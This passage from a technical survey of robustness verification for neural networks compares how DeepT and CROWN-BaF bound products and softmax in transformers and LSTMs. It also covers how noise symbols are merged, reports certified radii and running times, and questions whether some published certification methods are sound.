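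For a single product, the Fast rule gives the two midpoint planes from the section on products. The terms c₁c₂ + c₁q + c₂p form a plane, and w₁w₂ is the distance from that plane to each bound. If backsubstitution uses these planes, parallel ReLU lines and the zonotope's range for r, it also gives −1.125 to 0.75. Backsubstitution does better in the table because it uses the range 0 to 1 for r. The Precise rule also accounts for the symbols that the two factors share, which the planes do not.

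Halving the perturbation halves p and q, so the error from pq falls to a quarter. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) notes that the error of interval bounds on attention shrinks only in proportion to the perturbation, and that nobody has established how quickly the error shrinks for whole transformer verifiers that use linear bounds or zonotopes.

### Products in recurrent networks

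An LSTM raises a similar problem at every time step, because it multiplies the output of a sigmoid by the output of a tanh. POPQORN, an early verifier for recurrent networks, searched for the bounding planes by gradient descent. Cert-RNN, a zonotope verifier from 2021, instead treats sigmoid(x) · tanh(y) as one function of x and y and chooses the planes based on the ranges of x and y.

Zhang and colleagues count up to nine cases for this choice, because each input's curve can bend upward over its whole range, bend downward, or do both. *RNN-Guard* (2023) also encloses the combined function between two planes and otherwise treats it like a single tanh. This adds one noise symbol, whereas relaxing the sigmoid, the tanh and their product separately would add three.

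The same approach would be impractical for softmax, which can have many inputs. Zhang and colleagues calculate that it would have to distinguish up to 3ⁿ cases for n scores.

### Softmax without a product

DeepT relaxes softmax in steps, as CROWN-BaF does, but it uses a form that needs no multiplication. Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(sᵢ) turns the attention weight of word i into

1/(exp(s₁ − sᵢ) + exp(s₂ − sᵢ) + … + exp(sₙ − sᵢ)).

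A zonotope computes the differences between scores without error. One of them is always zero, so the denominator contains an exact 1.

In the earlier example, two words have scores between −0.5 and 0.5, so the difference d = s₂ − s₁ lies between −1 and 1. A tangent to the exponential near d = 0 gives the parallel bounds 0.99d + 1.00 and 0.99d + 1.73. The denominator then lies between 1.01 and 3.72, and the attention weight of word 1 between 0.04 and 0.99. CROWN-BaF's formulas gave 0.22 to 1.50 for this weight, and the exact range is 0.27 to 0.73.

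The new form helps far more when the scores vary more. If both scores lie between −1 and 1, it keeps the upper bound just below 1, whereas the product formulas gave about 137. This depends on the choice of lines. The parallel lines with the smallest area between them would let the computed denominator fall to −1.89, and the reciprocal would then have no finite bounds. To avoid this, the tangent must stay positive over the whole range, as in CROWN-BaF.

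*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) avoids the reciprocal form for this reason. It computes each weight as a sigmoid of the negative log-sum-exp of the score differences, so no denominator can reach zero. It also claims that the literature contained no sound treatment of softmax for sets of inputs, although Bonaert and colleagues had presented one for DeepT in 2021.

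Shared symbols help again after softmax, when the network uses the weights to average the values. The two weights in the example always add up to 1, but adding their computed ranges allows any total between 0.08 and 1.98. In the zonotope, the terms in d have opposite signs and cancel, which leaves a total between 0.61 and 1.45. The remaining error comes from relaxing the exponentials and reciprocals of the two weights separately.

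### Removing noise symbols

The number of symbols grows quickly in a transformer. Suppose a layer has four attention heads and receives 32 words with 256 coordinates each. The steps above can add one symbol for each of these results:

| Step | New symbols |
|---|---|
| Scores | 4,096 |
| Exponentials of score differences | 126,976 |
| Reciprocals | 4,096 |
| Attention outputs | 8,192 |
| Total | 143,360 |

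Storing a coefficient on each noise symbol for all 8,192 attention outputs takes 4.7 GB, and every further layer adds a similar number of symbols. DeepT therefore merges some symbols to limit their number.

A common way to reduce the number of symbols is to rank them by the sum of their absolute coefficients, keep those with the largest sums, and replace the rest with one new symbol per neuron. The new symbol's coefficient is the sum of the absolute values it replaces, so each neuron's own range stays the same. However, the new symbols are independent, so an error that two neurons used to share can no longer cancel. For example, if two neurons both equal x + 0.1e, their difference is zero. Once each has its own symbol in place of e, the difference ranges from −0.2 to 0.2.

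In the small network, the precision lost depends on which symbol the verifier removes. Suppose it has to remove either e₃ or e₄ after computing s₁ and s₂. Removing e₄ doesn't change the final range, because both of its paths reach the output with a positive coefficient. Removing e₃ widens the range by 4.91 on each side, because its two paths partly cancel. But a rule that removes the symbol with the smaller coefficient total would choose e₃, whose coefficients add up to 8.75, against 9.64 for e₄. Such a rule doesn't account for cancellation in later layers.

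Removing both symbols gives −65.51 to 57.52, the same result as forward linear functions, because a zonotope that keeps only the input symbols is equivalent to forward linear propagation with parallel lines. DeepT's precision therefore depends on how many symbols it may keep, and ranges from that of backsubstitution on ReLU networks down to that of forward linear functions.

According to the *DeepT* documentation, the experiments that use only DeepT-Fast and CROWN-BaF need a graphics card with at least 11 GB of memory. Reproducing all the experiments requires 24 GB.

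### Radii and running times

Bonaert and colleagues claim in their abstract that their average certified radii are 28 times larger than the state of the art. They don't name the competing verifier, the norm or the network depth there, and all three matter a great deal.

Zhang and colleagues ran DeepT and CROWN-BaF on Yelp models with a width of 128, but in separate experiments. They don't say which version of DeepT they used. The table gives the average certified radii for one perturbed word.

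| Layers | Norm | CROWN-BaF | DeepT | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ℓ1 | 0.573 | 0.795 | 1.4 |
| 3 | ℓ2 | 0.137 | 0.194 | 1.4 |
| 3 | ℓ∞ | 0.015 | 0.021 | 1.4 |
| 6 | ℓ1 | 0.022 | 0.243 | 11 |
| 6 | ℓ2 | 0.0056 | 0.088 | 16 |
| 6 | ℓ∞ | 0.00058 | 0.011 | 19 |
| 12 | ℓ1 | Not tested | 0.088 | – |
| 12 | ℓ2 | Not tested | 0.025 | – |
| 12 | ℓ∞ | Not tested | 0.0028 | – |

The two experiments may have used different sentences, but this is unlikely to explain the gap at six layers. When Zhang and colleagues tested CROWN-BaF on three groups of sentences with different lengths, its average ℓ2 radius never exceeded 0.010, and DeepT's radius is almost nine times that. A factor of 28 is therefore plausible for a deep network, but at three layers the advantage is only about 40%.

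DeepT's radii also shrink more slowly with depth than CROWN-BaF's. From three to six layers, the ℓ2 radius falls by a factor of 2.2 with DeepT and 24 with CROWN-BaF.

DeepT's radius search took about 24 seconds per word with three layers, 48 to 50 with six and 92 to 112 with twelve. The time grew roughly in proportion to depth, as expected if the number of symbols has a fixed limit. DeepT took about four times as long as CROWN-BaF with three layers and about twice as long with six.

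DeepT also uses a better form of softmax, so these results don't show how much of the gain comes from shared symbols. Zhang and colleagues tested the one-step softmax relaxation from their method, GaLileo, both in the style of CROWN-BaF and with zonotopes. At six layers, the average ℓ2 radius was 0.0081 in the CROWN-BaF style and 0.078 with zonotopes, even though the zonotope version has to use parallel planes. This suggests that the shared symbols account for much of the difference, but the evidence is weak because GaLileo's published softmax formulas are not sound in general.

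The zonotope version of GaLileo took about half as long as DeepT. Its radii were 9 to 11% larger than DeepT's with three layers, up to 18% smaller with six, and 2.3 to 3.1 times larger with twelve. Zhang and colleagues attribute the uneven results to the parallel bounds. The same doubts about soundness apply here.

### Two different baselines

Huang and colleagues write that DeepT doesn't outperform Shi and colleagues' backward propagation in verification results but is notably more efficient. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, describe DeepT as more precise than CROWN-BaF but slower.

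The two statements almost certainly refer to different baselines. Shi and colleagues' 2020 paper contains both the mixed method, CROWN-BaF, and a fully backward variant. Huang and colleagues describe a procedure that repeats its backward steps until it reaches the input, without switching to stored functions at attention layers. Their running times also fit a full backward pass. Their baseline took up to 21 seconds to check one perturbation size on a three-layer model of width 256. On Zhang and colleagues' models of the same depth and width, CROWN-BaF took about 6 seconds for a whole radius search, which involves many such checks, though the hardware and feed-forward layers differed.

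On this reading, DeepT lies between the two in both precision and time. Huang and colleagues cite DeepT but didn't run it, so their experiments don't compare it with full backward propagation.

If DeepT is no more precise than the fully backward variant, that variant's radii should also be at least 1.4 times as large as CROWN-BaF's on three-layer models like Zhang and colleagues'. Shi and colleagues found almost no difference between the fully backward variant and CROWN-BaF, but they tested small and probably shallow models. Their comparison may therefore greatly understate how much precision CROWN-BaF loses in deeper networks.

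### Zonotopes in deeper transformers

Richer kinds of zonotope don't necessarily solve the problem of depth. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested a variant called CPZ on a four-layer synthetic transformer. When the verifier propagated the set layer by layer at a perturbation size of 0.005, it certified only 12.5% of one type of query at the second layer and none at the third. At 0.01, it certified none at either layer.

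An alternative in the same work replaces all layers before the one under study with a single linear approximation around the unperturbed input, so the number of symbols no longer depends on depth. Its certification rates were within 7.5 percentage points of those from sampling, which combined 5,000 random inputs per query with a search for counterexamples.

A linear approximation is sound only if the verifier adds a bound on its error. The published bound is 2Kε√n, where K is a Lipschitz constant (a limit on how fast the output can change) and n is the number of input dimensions. But the same constant limits the total change in the output to Kε√n, half as much, so adding the full error bound would give a looser result than using the Lipschitz constant alone. The close match with sampling is hard to explain unless the experiments left this error out or estimated it another way, and if they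 left it out, the results are not proofs.
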